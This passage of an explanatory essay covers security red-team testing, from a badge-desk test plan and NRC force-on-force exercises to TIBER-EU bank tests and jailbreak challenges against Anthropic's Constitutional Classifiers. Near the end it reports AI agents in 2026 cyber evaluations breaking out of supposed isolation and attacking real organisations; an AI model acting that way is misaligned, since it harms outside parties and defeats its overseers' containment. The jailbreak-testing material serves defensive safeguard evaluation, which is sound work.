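- The test asks whether someone with no right to be in the building can reach the server room, and whether anyone stops or reports them.
- The operations director approves the test and tells one deputy. The guards, their employer, the reception staff and the personnel office hear about it when it is over.
- Three testers come from an outside firm that has never worked in the building. They get the same fee whatever they find.
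- The testers start with the address and the goal. They may use anything they can find online or see from the street. After two weeks the director gives them the guard's written instructions, and they note which later attempts depended on these.
- They may try every entrance, including the loading bay, and may talk to staff, cleaners and couriers. The landlord and the cleaning company have agreed to this. The alarm company has not, so the testers list it as untested.
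- The test lasts four weeks and can take place at any hour. At least three attempts happen between half past eight and a quarter past nine on a working morning.
- The testers choose their own methods and change them when they like. They may not use force, threaten anyone or set off the fire alarm. The director checks how the gate behaves in a fire during the next planned drill.
- The payroll office, which doesn't supply the desk's list, gives the director the names of recent leavers. One tester carries a copied badge in the name of the contractor whom the company dismissed last month.
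- The director leaves one ground-floor window unlatched on an agreed night, without telling the testers.
- Before the first attempt, the director and the testers each write down how many attempts they expect to succeed.
- A tester wins by standing in the server room for one minute. If the guard turns her away and she gets in through the loading bay an hour later, the desk has worked and the building has failed, and the testers record both.
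- For every attempt the testers record the route, the method, who noticed, whom that person told and how long it took anyone to act.
- The deputy counts the genuine visitors whom the guard wrongly refuses during the same four weeks, because a guard who let nobody in would otherwise get a perfect score.
- The final report gives the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and lists every rule that a real thief would have ignored.

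## How capable should the simulated attacker be?

The plan for the badge desk does not specify how skilled the three testers should be or how much money they may spend. A teenager who tries the door handle, a burglar with two weeks to prepare and a foreign intelligence service with a year would each get a different result from the same desk. Some testers assume the strongest attacker they can, while others copy the attackers they expect. In a few industries, an authority decides how strong an attacker the defenders must be able to stop, and the testers simulate that attacker.

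### The worst-case attacker

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works, so that only the key needs to be secret. The reasoning applies beyond ciphers. Many people have to know a design to use it, so it tends to leak, and replacing it afterwards is slow and expensive, whereas changing a key is easy. For example, if the guard at the badge desk never checks expiry dates, anyone who learns this from a former guard can get in with an expired badge.

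Nasr and colleagues, who broke the twelve language-model defences, cite Kerckhoffs and extend the argument to resources. They want testers to assume that the attacker knows the design and has a computing budget that is "not artificially restricted". They accept defences that would take more computation to break than current technology can deliver, but not one that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors could break in a day.

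Even a worst-case attacker therefore has limits. In cryptography, a typical security proof covers every attacker whose computing time stays within a stated bound.

The attraction of this approach is that one result could cover everyone. Let $A_b$ be the set of attacks open to someone with budget $b$, counting knowledge, time and skill as well as money. If a bigger budget only ever adds attacks, then for any $b \le b'$

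$$\max_{a \in A_b} S(a,d) \;\le\; \max_{a \in A_{b'}} S(a,d).$$

A control that holds against everything in the larger set also holds against everything in the smaller one, but testing can rarely show that a control is that strong. A proof can, but it needs assumptions about what the attacker can access. Shkolnikov's proof, for example, holds however clever the attacker is, even if a supplier has secretly trained the language model to evade the protection, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can tamper with the program that enforces the rules.

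### The likely attacker

The main reason to imitate likely attackers, as the CBEST tests do, is that no organisation can fix every weakness, and the ones that real attackers use deserve attention first.

In *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, Shank and Nahorney (2026) argue that red teams often work on the wrong weaknesses. They write for Expel, a company that monitors its customers' systems for intruders, and compared the red team exercises its analysts had noticed with real attacks. Only 2.5 per cent of all incidents involved cloud infrastructure, but red teams caused about a third of those.

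Red teams and real attackers also used different methods. On individual machines such as laptops and servers, attempts to collect passwords were 17 percentage points more common among red teams than among real attackers. In the cloud, red teams tried to move between systems, but no real attacker in the data did. Real attackers did more to avoid detection. They also stole data and set up ways to keep their access to machines, but no red team in the data did either of these things.

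Shank and Nahorney argue that the way clients judge red teams pushes the teams to get in by any means. A client who reads that the team found no way in may wonder whether to hire a better one next year. Shank and Nahorney recommend basing tests on how often real attackers use each technique, and telling the team in advance that "no access obtained" is an acceptable result.

A similar but stronger objection applies to worst-case testing. Most attackers are not experts, and a defender who spends the whole budget on stopping experts may leave the system vulnerable to everyone else. A worst-case test can also hide a large difference between two controls. In the hypothetical example below, 100 people attack each control in a year.

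| Type of attacker | Number | Success against control A | Success against control B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunist | 90 | 50% | 2% |
| Skilled criminal | 9 | 80% | 40% |
| Expert | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Expected break-ins | | 53.2 | 6.4 |

A tester who sends only the expert sees both controls fail every time. The owner might then buy whichever is cheaper, even though A would let in about eight times as many attackers as B.

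The usual reply is that skill spreads. If someone publishes a tool that lets any opportunist do what a skilled criminal can do, the expected number of break-ins against B rises from 6.4 to 40.6, though the control is unchanged. Something like this happened soon after CISA's red team entered the federal agency, when an exploit for the same flaw was added to a public hacking toolkit.

The weight this reply deserves depends on how quickly the owner can change the control. A company that can update its spam filter overnight can base its tests on the attackers it sees, but a bank buying a vault door to last thirty years has to consider what burglars will be able to do by the end of that period.

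Intelligence about attackers is also biased because it covers only the ones somebody noticed. An intruder whom Expel's analysts catch looking around a cloud account never gets the chance to move to another system, and one who escapes notice does not appear in the data at all. The lack of such movement in Expel's data is therefore weak evidence that real attackers don't need it. A criminal group as good as CISA's red team would not have appeared in the federal agency's statistics. Expel's data is stronger evidence of what attackers do. The analysts saw real attackers stealing data and securing lasting access, so a red team that never tries either is leaving out things real attackers do, even if its client's rules are the reason.

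A tester who copies only known attackers has made a design-time assumption, that the next attacker will resemble the last.

### An attacker fixed by an authority

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates nuclear power plants in the United States, has written a description, called the design basis threat, of the attackers that plants have to defend against. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, Wells (2004) explains that it sets out the number of attackers, their training, and the weapons and tactics they can use. The details are secret. Each plant writes a security plan to defeat these attackers.

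The NRC called the version it issued in 2003 the "largest reasonable threat" that a regulated private guard force should have to face under existing law. That is a judgement about what a government can ask of a company as well as about enemies. A larger force might exist, but the plant would not be responsible for defeating it alone. The NRC dealt with attacks from the air separately, for example.

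With a cap of this kind, the plant's owner knows what to build and pay for, but also has a financial interest in keeping the cap low. While revising its definition of the threat in early 2003, the NRC asked intelligence agencies, police forces and the nuclear industry for comments.

The cap can also be out of date. The NRC first issued the design basis threat in 1977 and had revised it twice by 2004. The 1993 revision followed the first attack on the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at the Three Mile Island plant, and the 2003 revision followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* argues that the earlier requirements had fallen behind the real threat. It adds that al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 and decided against it partly because the plotters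 wrongly believed the airspace was protected. The Union is a long-standing critic of the NRC, but the dates of the revisions support its point.

### How the mock attacks work

The NRC has tested plants with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises, since 1991. A 2005 law requires these exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the design basis threat "to the maximum extent practicable", and the NRC must deal with any conflict of interest that could affect the result.

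A background paper by the NRC describes the procedure as it stood at the start of 2026. Inspectors first spent a week at the plant touring the site, studying the defence plan and talking through possible attacks. They chose the scenarios and gave them to the mock attackers, who worked out a detailed plan and rehearsed it. After a gap of two weeks, which the NRC was extending to three from 2027, the two sides fought with blank-firing weapons and laser equipment that registers hits. The attackers won if they reached and "destroyed" everything in a target set, a group of equipment whose loss could damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

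The plant therefore had weeks of notice. Some of its staff also saw the attack plan because they had to prepare the referees' instructions. An exercise like this can show whether prepared guards can defeat a force of a certain size, but not how ready they are at 4 a.m. on an ordinary Sunday. It also depends on the people who know the plan keeping it from the guards, which didn't happen in the Y-12 test.

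Giving reactor guards notice of a mock attack makes sense because they carry loaded weapons, and a surprise could get someone killed. After September 2001 the NRC suspended the exercises, partly because it thought they were unsafe while the guards were on high alert.

### Who plays the attackers

In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut employed the guards who had seen the simulations at Y-12. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, protested to the NRC that Wackenhut also guarded 30 of the country's 64 nuclear plants. At those plants, Wackenhut's attackers would be fighting its own guards. Wells told Congress that September that the company's relationship with the industry raised questions about the attackers' independence.

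Having a guard company supply the attackers can cause trouble even if nobody cheats. The red teams that Shank and Nahorney describe try too hard to get in because they want to be hired again. A guard company has the opposite incentive, because whenever its attackers succeed, a customer fails the test, and perhaps its own guards do too.

At the start of 2026, the nuclear industry still managed the mock attackers. The Nuclear Energy Institute ran one team, and the plant operators Entergy and NextEra ran another. NRC inspectors and advisers from the US military's Special Operations Command supervised both teams. The NRC also chose the scenarios and provided the laser equipment, so the industry controlled only part of each test.

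### The rules in 2026

That division is now changing. In February, King (2026) set out the NRC staff's plans in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*. A plant, rather than the NRC, could write the scenario for its own exercise. The NRC would still choose the targets, the direction of attack and the features of the threat to include, and would approve the finished scenario. Inspectors would also stop labelling exercises "effective" or "ineffective". King argued that the labels had turned exercises into contests, and that pauses and simulated events can distort the outcome.

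*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the commissioners approved both changes in April and went further. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will stop running exercises and will observe one that the plant runs. Until then, the commissioners kept NRC-run exercises at one per cycle. The staff had wanted two, because a single exercise may end quickly or test only one line of attack.

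In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), NRC official Jeremy Groom defended the plants' larger role. "They know their facilities better than we do," he said, and he expected this to make the scenarios more realistic. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, Edwin Lyman calls the future exercises "a stage-managed event" and compares them to professional wrestling.

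Groom is right that plant staff know useful things, and an attacker with a helper inside could know them too. But the same staff devised the defence, so they are likely to overlook its weaknesses, and they gain nothing by finding an attack that beats it. The NRC's own background paper gives a reason for caution, reporting that exercises still reveal weaknesses that nobody could see in the written plans, even at plants that have been through several. King also acknowledged that the quality of scenarios might vary between plants and that people might doubt the independence of the tests. The NRC could cheaply check the quality of the plants' scenarios by continuing to write a few itself and comparing how the guards do against each kind.

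A less visible change concerns the strength of the attackers. King told the commissioners that the staff planned to adopt an industry-drafted scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat one exercise could include. The system would concentrate on the most probable features, to keep scenarios reasonable for a private guard force. He conceded that people might think the exercises do not test the full threat.

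For any single exercise that hit the limit, the perception would be correct. Suppose the threat has ten features and the limit is six per exercise. A series of exercises could test all ten, but never more than six together, while real attackers could combine as many as they liked. The plant would still need to be able to defeat the whole design basis threat, but each exercise would test it against a weaker attacker, chosen because that attacker was likely.

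NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a rule proposed in June, would keep the design basis threat but loosen the requirements for guards. Plants would no longer need at least ten armed responders, and with the NRC's approval they could rely entirely on police or other outside forces. Each guard would have to take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of once a year, although the plant would still hold one annually. The NRC argues that the plants' training programmes are mature and that guards have consistently kept up their skills. The exercises are part of the evidence for that claim, so having guards take part less often would make the claim harder to check.

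### When is it fair to call an attack unrealistic?

Defenders who lose a test often object that no real attacker could have done what the testers did. Sometimes they are right, for example when the testers borrowed the site manager's master key. Defenders with a fair objection can name what the testers had and explain why a real attacker could not get it. The objection that nobody would go to that much trouble is weaker, because it is a guess about attackers' motives, and the designers may have made the same guess when they built the control.

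Some may also object that certain attacks are hard to stage fairly. King wrote that the NRC's staff planned to stop using exercises to test certain tactics for this reason. His example was unattended openings, which are narrow pathways that cross a security boundary. In an exercise these often lead to artificial fights and disputed results, so it is reasonable to leave them out. But an attack that is hard to stage isn't necessarily hard to carry out, and the plant should count the opening as untested until someone has examined it in another way. King did say that other inspections would look at such pathways.

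The defender may also argue that the attack was stronger than the rules require. At a nuclear plant, this is a good argument that the owner has met its obligations, but it doesn't protect the people who live nearby. If attackers of that strength exist, the government has to decide who will stop them.

Under the NRC's procedure, plants could also challenge a scenario as unrealistic before the exercise. This is much better than hearing the objection afterwards, when only the losing side has a reason to raise it. The organisers of any test could ask the defenders to state in advance which attacks they would reject as unrealistic, and why. Some of the answers will be useful to the testers because they show what the defenders are assuming.

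### Matching the attacker to the claim

The right attacker depends on what the owner wants to be able to say after the test.

| Attacker in the test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | The control may hold against weaker attackers too, if the testers searched hard | Someone with enough knowledge and resources can beat the control |
| Likely | Attackers like those seen recently would probably fail | Real attackers could get in now |
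| Fixed by an authority | The defender met the required standard in the conditions tested | The defender fell short of the standard |

If a control stops a strong attacker, that is some evidence that it would stop weaker ones, and if it fails against a weak attacker, that is strong evidence that it would fail against stronger ones. Stopping a weak attacker or failing against a strong one is much less informative. A desk that stops a teenager may not stop a burglar, and a desk that a foreign intelligence service can get past may stop nearly everyone else. An owner who claims that a control is secure without saying against whom is in effect claiming that it would withstand the worst case, and only a worst-case test is relevant to that claim.

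Testing against attackers of several strengths shows where the control starts to fail, and so roughly what an attacker needs to beat it, which is often what an owner most needs to know. In the invented example, it distinguishes control A from control B. It also shows how much margin an owner has if attack skills spread. A control that fails only against an expert with a year to prepare has more margin than one that fails against a burglar with a weekend, even if both would keep out all of last year's attackers.

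However, attackers can't always be ranked from weakest to strongest. A cleaner with a key can enter rooms that a brilliant hacker in another country can't, but lacks the technical skill to read some files that the hacker can read. The inequality above holds only when the stronger attacker can do everything the weaker one can. A set of tests should therefore vary the attacker's access and knowledge as well as skill and money.

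It also makes sense to begin with the weakest attacker. If a stranger with a home-made card gets past the badge desk on the first morning, the owner can fix the weakness before paying someone to study the guard for two weeks.

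## How is a realistic test run on live systems without doing harm?

A realistic test attacks systems that people depend on, so it can cause the kind of damage it is supposed to prevent. TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), the European Central Bank's framework for testing banks and other financial institutions, is meant to make such tests safe enough to run on live systems. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (January 2025) sets out the current version.

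### What EU law requires

National authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but many institutions must run tests of this kind under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law on computer failures and attacks in finance. DORA's article *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) calls them threat-led penetration tests (TLPT) and requires the institutions it covers to run one at least every three years, though an authority can ask for them more or less often.

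*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed rules and follows TIBER-EU closely. It covers systemically important banks, the clearing houses and securities depositories that other institutions rely on, and the largest exchanges and insurers. It also covers payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. An authority can exempt an institution whose importance or risks don't justify a test. Most institutions never have to run one. According to FMA's *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial regulator, the duty applies only to selected institutions, which the regulator informs.

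### Who knows about the test

Suppose a country's authorities consider a bank with four million customers systemically important. The authority starts the test by sending the bank a letter. The bank appoints someone to lead the test and, within three months, sends the authority a plan that includes a code name for the bank. It also sets up a small control team to manage the test.

The board knows about the test because it has to approve the scope. Everyone else who defends the bank's systems, including staff at outside suppliers, belongs to the blue team and must not know. The European Commission says that security staff who expected a test would probably be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Keeping the test secret avoids assuming that defenders are always as watchful as they would be if they expected a test.

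The authority assigns a test manager, who follows every stage and can refuse to recognise the test if someone leaks it or cheats. The guards at Y-12 had seen their attackers' plans in advance, so their four wins would probably not have counted under these rules.

### Choosing what to attack

Within six months of the letter, the bank lists its critical or important functions. These are functions whose failure would seriously harm its finances, services or ability to meet its legal obligations. This bank lists six, including card payments, transfers to other banks and online banking. The ECB suggests listing no more than ten.

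For each system that supports these functions, the control team sets at least one "flag", an objective for the testers to reach. One flag might be the ability to alter a file of outgoing transfers before it leaves the bank. The testers may enter through any part of the bank's network, even one far from that file, such as a laptop in the marketing department. This way, the test doesn't assume that attackers will approach a system from the side where its defences are strongest.

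The bank draws up the list itself, so it could be tempted to leave out a neglected system. It must explain why it left out any critical function, and the authority must approve the list.

### Intelligence and scenarios

An outside company gathers intelligence, usually over four to six weeks. It looks for things an attacker could use, such as staff passwords, software with known flaws, web addresses that resemble the bank's own and employees' posts about their work. It also reports which groups are most likely to attack the bank, their motives and their usual methods. This intelligence is gathered so that the test isn't based on the assumption that outsiders know only what the bank has chosen to tell them.

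Real attackers may have months to prepare, and they can break the law. To make up for this, the bank gives the company an overview of each system and examples of recent attacks. The ECB wants this help limited to what an advanced attacker could have learned with more time and fewer scruples. The bank's documents may also contain its assumptions. For example, a network diagram may omit a forgotten server, so the testers should check the documents as they go.

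The company then proposes a range of scenarios, and the leader of the control team chooses at least three. In this bank's test, a criminal gang tries to redirect transfers, a state-backed group tries to stop card payments, and another gang tries to steal customer records. Together, these cover altered data, interrupted services and stolen information, as the ECB requires. One scenario may use an attack that nobody has seen yet, which partly offsets the weakness of relying on past attackers.

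A bank that chooses its own attackers could make the test easier by picking scenarios it feels ready for, even though the test manager comments on the choice and has to approve the intelligence report.

### Twelve weeks of attacks

The testers spend two or three weeks turning the scenarios into a plan, with alternatives in case a method fails. The attacks then last at least 12 weeks. The testers report every week and can change the plan if the control team and the test manager agree. The long test period and flexible plan help avoid the assumptions that an attacker will give up after a few days and will stick to a method that isn't working.

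Twelve weeks is still short compared with some real attacks. CISA's red team worked inside and around the federal agency for five months before it told the defenders.

Suppose by the fifth week the testers playing the criminal gang control an employee's computer but can't get from the office network to the transfer system. The control team may give them a "leg-up", such as an account on the other side of the barrier. The European Commission allows this only when the testers can't advance on their own and have no reasonable alternative. According to the ECB, the control team should not use a leg-up to hand over a flag or switch off a security control.

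Without the leg-up, the bank would learn that one barrier had held for a few weeks, but nothing about the controls behind it. Leg-ups therefore guard against the assumption that the inner controls don't matter because the outer ones will hold. The testers have to record each leg-up, because from that point the scenario is in effect an assumed breach test.

In the eighth week an analyst spots the testers and raises the alarm. At least one member of the control team is near the top of the bank's chain for reporting incidents, so the alarm reaches someone who knows about the test. That person can stop the bank from calling the police or warning other banks. With the test manager's agreement, the control team may tell the analyst about the test and ask them to keep it secret while it continues.

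This avoids a false emergency, but it cuts short the bank's response. The bank learns how quickly the analyst noticed and whom the analyst told, but not whether senior managers would have shut down the transfer system in time.

If the test can't continue in secret, the testers and defenders may work together as a last resort. For example, the defenders may catch the testers and then let them carry on. Time spent working together counts towards the 12 weeks, so readers of the results should check for how many of those weeks the defenders didn't know about the test.

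### Replay and repair

When the attacks end, the control team tells the defenders about the test. The testers have four weeks to write a report, and the defenders then write their own, matching what they noticed to what the testers did. Within ten weeks of the last attack, the two sides go through the whole test together.

In this bank, the defenders believe they caught the intrusion on its second day, but the testers' log shows that the testers had been inside for seven weeks and that someone had closed an early alert as a false alarm. The replay keeps the bank from assuming that the defenders' records are complete. The two sides also discuss what the testers could have done with more time, so that the bank doesn't assume a system is safe just because the testers didn't capture its flag. They then hold a joint exercise, called purple teaming because it mixes red and blue, in which they can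 try attacks the testers didn't have time for.

The authority checks that both reports are complete, and the bank then has eight weeks to submit a repair plan. For each weakness, the plan must give the cause, the proposed repair, when it should be finished and who is responsible. It must also describe the risk of leaving the weakness alone and any risk in repairing it. Requiring the cause guards against assuming that closing the testers' route removes the weakness, a mistake the Bank of England warned about after its own tests.

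The test has no pass mark. The authority certifies only that the bank ran the test properly, not how secure the bank is. The certificate lists any critical function in scope that the testers did not attack.

If the bank uses all the time allowed for preparation and reporting, the whole process takes 14 or 15 months, and longer if the authority is slow to check the reports. The attacks take up only about three of those months.

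Britain's CBEST, which began in 2014, follows much the same sequence of preparation, intelligence, attack and repair. Again, only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. TIBER-EU also has to work across borders, so authorities in one EU country can accept a test that another country's authorities have supervised, and a bank with branches in several countries doesn't have to repeat the test in each.

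### Outages

A test on live systems can crash a server, damage data or expose customers' records. The bank in the example therefore checks beforehand that it can restore its systems from backups, and the control team can stop the test at any time. The European Commission sets minimum standards for outside testers. Their manager needs at least five years of experience, and at least two other members of the testing team need two years each. The testers must also be insured and supply five references.

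The rules forbid testers from deliberately interrupting a critical function. In the card payment scenario, they have to stop once they can show they have the access needed to halt payments, so the bank doesn't find out how it would cope if every card stopped working on a Saturday afternoon.

A harmless imitation can sometimes fill part of this gap. CISA published an advisory in November 2024 about a three-month test of a critical infrastructure organisation. Near the end, the red team ran imitation ransomware that didn't encrypt any files. Only two of the nine users who saw it reported it. One closed the program repeatedly and carried on working.

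Defenders can also cause an outage by responding correctly to what they think is a real attack. In the same test, the defenders noticed that someone was using a powerful account key at odd times and traced the activity to a server that managed many others. Shutting it down would have interrupted hundreds of systems. The few insiders who knew about the test identified the activity as the red team's, so the server stayed on. EU rules require the control team to plan for this by including the blue team's actions in its risk assessment.

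### Leftover tools

The red team in that test entered through a web shell it found already in place. A web shell is a small program on a web server that lets someone run commands on the server remotely. CISA attributes it in one place to a third party's earlier security assessment. Elsewhere, CISA reports that the organisation thought it was probably left over from its vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outsiders look for flaws and report them. In both accounts, it came from earlier security testing, and the defenders hadn't known it was there.

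The team's own first attempt, which sent deceptive emails to 13 people, had failed. One recipient ran two malicious programs, but a security product the team didn't know about blocked both. An old test by someone else had left an easier way into the system.

The organisation's security staff had warned managers about the outdated software whose flaw made the web shell possible, and the managers had accepted the risk. After someone in the disclosure programme exploited the flaw, the security staff gained the managers' support and installed a firewall to protect the server. But they set it only to monitor traffic, so it didn't block attacks. They either had no process for checking that the repair worked or didn't follow it properly. The repair was itself a control, and a short test could have disproved the assumption that it worked.

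Under the EU rules, testers must remove their malware and backdoors, securely delete any passwords they collected and tell the bank which accounts they compromised. The testers' tools must have switches that limit where and for how long they work. The rules also cover backups, because restoring a backup made during the test could bring the tools back.

The ECB would ideally leave the clean-up until after the replay, which may be ten weeks after the attacks stop. Waiting lets defenders study the tools, but it also leaves the tools on live systems for longer. It would be safer to cut off remote control immediately and keep only disabled copies for the replay.

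A red team that finds a serious flaw also has to decide whether to keep it secret. The team in the November 2024 advisory reported the web shell and the flaw immediately, since a real attacker could have used them too. The defenders started searching and, over several weeks, cut the team's access down to four machines. Eventually the team and the insiders agreed that the defenders should only watch and report, so the test could continue.

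Reporting the flaw was responsible, but it made the result harder to interpret, because the defenders' good performance after an official warning is weak evidence that they would have noticed the intrusion without one. Under TIBER-EU, the control team may also begin urgent repairs during a test, while trying not to reveal the test.

### Deceived staff and legal trouble

Testers lie to people, and an employee who is fooled may feel humiliated or fear for their job, though they may have done only what a busy, helpful person would do. The ECB requires the test plan to set ethical limits on deception and protect people's privacy, and it wants contracts to forbid threats, blackmail and bribery.

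Real criminals do threaten and bribe bank employees, so the bank should record those attacks as untested. It could discuss them with managers instead, asking what a bribed administrator could do alone and who would notice. It should also decide before the test that nobody will be punished for being deceived. Otherwise employees may learn to hide their mistakes, and the bank needs to know quickly when someone clicks a malicious link.

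Some of what testers do would be a crime without permission from someone entitled to give it. In September 2019 sheriff's deputies arrested two testers at a county courthouse in Iowa. The state's court administration had hired their company to test the building's security, and the testers had a letter to prove it. But the courthouse belonged to the county, and the sheriff did not accept that the state could authorise a break-in. The testers went to jail and faced burglary charges, which prosecutors reduced to trespass and then dropped in early 2020.

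The testers had assumed that their client could give permission for the building. A bank can easily make the same mistake about a rented office or a supplier's computers. The ECB recommends a thorough legal analysis before the test and supplier contracts that allow testing. Testers who enter buildings also need a contact who will answer the phone at night and whose authority the police will recognise.

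### Harm to outsiders

A mistake during a test could affect a bank's customers, its suppliers and the other banks it deals with, none of whom have agreed to the test. EU rules therefore require the control team to consider possible effects on third parties and the whole financial system. They also forbid testers to attack systems outside the agreed scope, but the scope itself must be correct. If it still includes an internet address that the bank has given up, the testers may attack an unrelated business that now uses it.

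Evaluations of AI agents caused this kind of harm in 2026. In July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations. The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during another cyber evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In these cases the evaluators were wrong about how the agents were isolated.

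A test's containment is itself a control, and its designers can overlook a way out. Before a dangerous test starts, people who did not build the containment should try to get out of it. During the test, someone should watch from outside for activity the containment is meant to block, and should be able to stop the whole test without asking permission.

### When a less realistic test is better

Testing on a copy of the system is better if an attack could do damage that the owner can't quickly undo. In the test CISA described, the red team reached a screen for monitoring industrial equipment and went no further because it had limited time left. The organisation could use a copy to find out what an intruder might have done next without putting the real equipment at risk. However, a copy lacks the live system's forgotten accounts, daily traffic and distracted staff, and it needs sound containment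 if the attack could spread.

An assumed breach test suits an owner who already accepts that someone will eventually get in and wants to know what would happen next. It can also save weeks of work, but it provides no evidence about the outer defences. If the organisation in the November 2024 advisory had given the red team an employee's account, the team might never have found the web shell, and a real attacker could have found it later.

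Automated simulation is most useful between larger tests. A bank that runs a red team test every three years will change its software and staff many times between tests, and the ECB describes TIBER tests as snapshots. A program can repeat the same harmless attacks every week and show when a control stops working. CISA's red team found such a fault when it created a powerful new account and no alert appeared, because someone had switched the alert off. After the organisation switched it back on, the team repeated the step and the alert worked.

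Simulation removes most of the attacker's freedom to adapt, and it may not show whether anyone acts on an alert. It can also make a control look better than it is. In the same test, security software removed a well-known malicious file that the red team had placed on a central server. The software would have passed a simulation that used only that file, though it detected only a few of the tools the team used in its real attack.

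## How are the safeguards of AI models tested by determined attackers?

A developer can give testers an exact copy of an AI model and its filters, which is hard to do for a bank's network. The testers can attack the copy thousands of times without harming a customer. The harder parts are finding people who will try as hard as a real attacker and telling whether an answer they extract is dangerous, since nobody is allowed to follow its instructions to find out. Much of this testing concerns safeguards against the worst kinds of misuse, such as making chemical or biological weapons.

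### Five steps from the UK institute

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests developers' safeguards before and after release. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers evaluate their own safeguards in five steps.

1. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what it is assuming. For example, a policy that forbids malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model.
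2. The developer describes the safeguards. Some, such as filters, stop users from getting harmful help. Others, such as identity checks, keep dangerous people from using the system at all, and a third group keeps the rest working over time.
3. The developer gathers evidence, which can come from red teams, fixed sets of attacks or automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect some of it or assess what the developer has collected.
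4. The developer plans when to test again, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. The developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and writes down why. UK AISI would like outsiders to review this justification and the public to see a version without the sensitive parts.

In the first step, the developer writes down some of the design-time assumptions, so a tester can try to make each one false. But the developer also writes the requirement, so it could follow all five steps and still set a target that is too easy. An outside reviewer should therefore examine the requirement as well as the evidence.

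### A filter trained on written rules

Anthropic has published test results for several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard made of language models trained to recognise forbidden content. Another model generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In the first version, one classifier read the user's request, and another read the answer as the protected model wrote it and could stop the answer partway.

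In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that each get detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a dangerous field. They had in mind a novice who wants to make a weapon, needs detailed help with many steps, and can't tell when an answer is wrong.

### The private challenge

Anthropic first tested the classifiers through a bounty programme, which pays people for finding and reporting flaws. HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes, helped to organise it. About 800 people applied, and Anthropic invited 405 based on their experience, available time and ethical judgement. About 183 took an active part.

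Participants spent two months looking for a single method that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. Each report could earn them up to $15,000, depending on how many of the questions it got answered. Anthropic told them how the system was built. For most of the programme, they could also revise a report once after learning which of their answers had passed.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that standard. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model would give, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and the best participant got answers to six across all their reports.

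The published total of "over 3,000 hours" is cautious. The best estimate from usage logs was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues adjusted this estimate using participants' self-reported hours, which may make it too high. Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 an hour on the best estimate. Experienced testers could probably earn more elsewhere, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that larger rewards might have produced stronger attacks.

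The system that resisted these attacks was impractical because it refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service.

Anthropic then built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. It tested this version with 10,000 jailbreak prompts generated by software, and the classifiers cut the prompts' success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. People had spent thousands of hours attacking the earlier, stricter version, but this one faced only automated tests. The paper's abstract gives the two sets of results close together, so a hurried reader could think that a single system had resisted the human attacks while hardly ever refusing a harmless request.

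### The public challenge

Anthropic's announcement *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) invited anyone to attack a protected model from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and an automated grader told participants whether they had passed. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every level and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

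Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline one. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

The table compares this challenge with the private one and with the test of a successor that Anthropic described in 2026.

| | Private challenge | Public challenge | 2026 successor |
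|---|---|---|---|
| Model protected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Attackers | 183 active, by invitation | 339, open to anyone | Bounty participants, number not given |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours | 1,736 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Largest single reward offered | $15,000 | $20,000 | $35,000 |
| Ordinary traffic refused | About 44% | Not given | 0.05% |
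| Universal jailbreaks found | None | One, plus a borderline case | None |

The public attackers succeeded with less total effort than the private ones, and each spent less time on average, about 11 hours compared with 26. It is unclear why, because the questions, participants and rewards all changed, and the classifiers may have changed too. If the public version refused far fewer harmless requests than the private one, that alone might explain the result.

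Anthropic points out two ways the demo was easier to beat than a system in normal use. Participants learned almost immediately whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could investigate people who kept triggering them and fix the weaknesses those people found. On the other hand, a real attacker doesn't have to stop after seven days.

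### The 2026 successor

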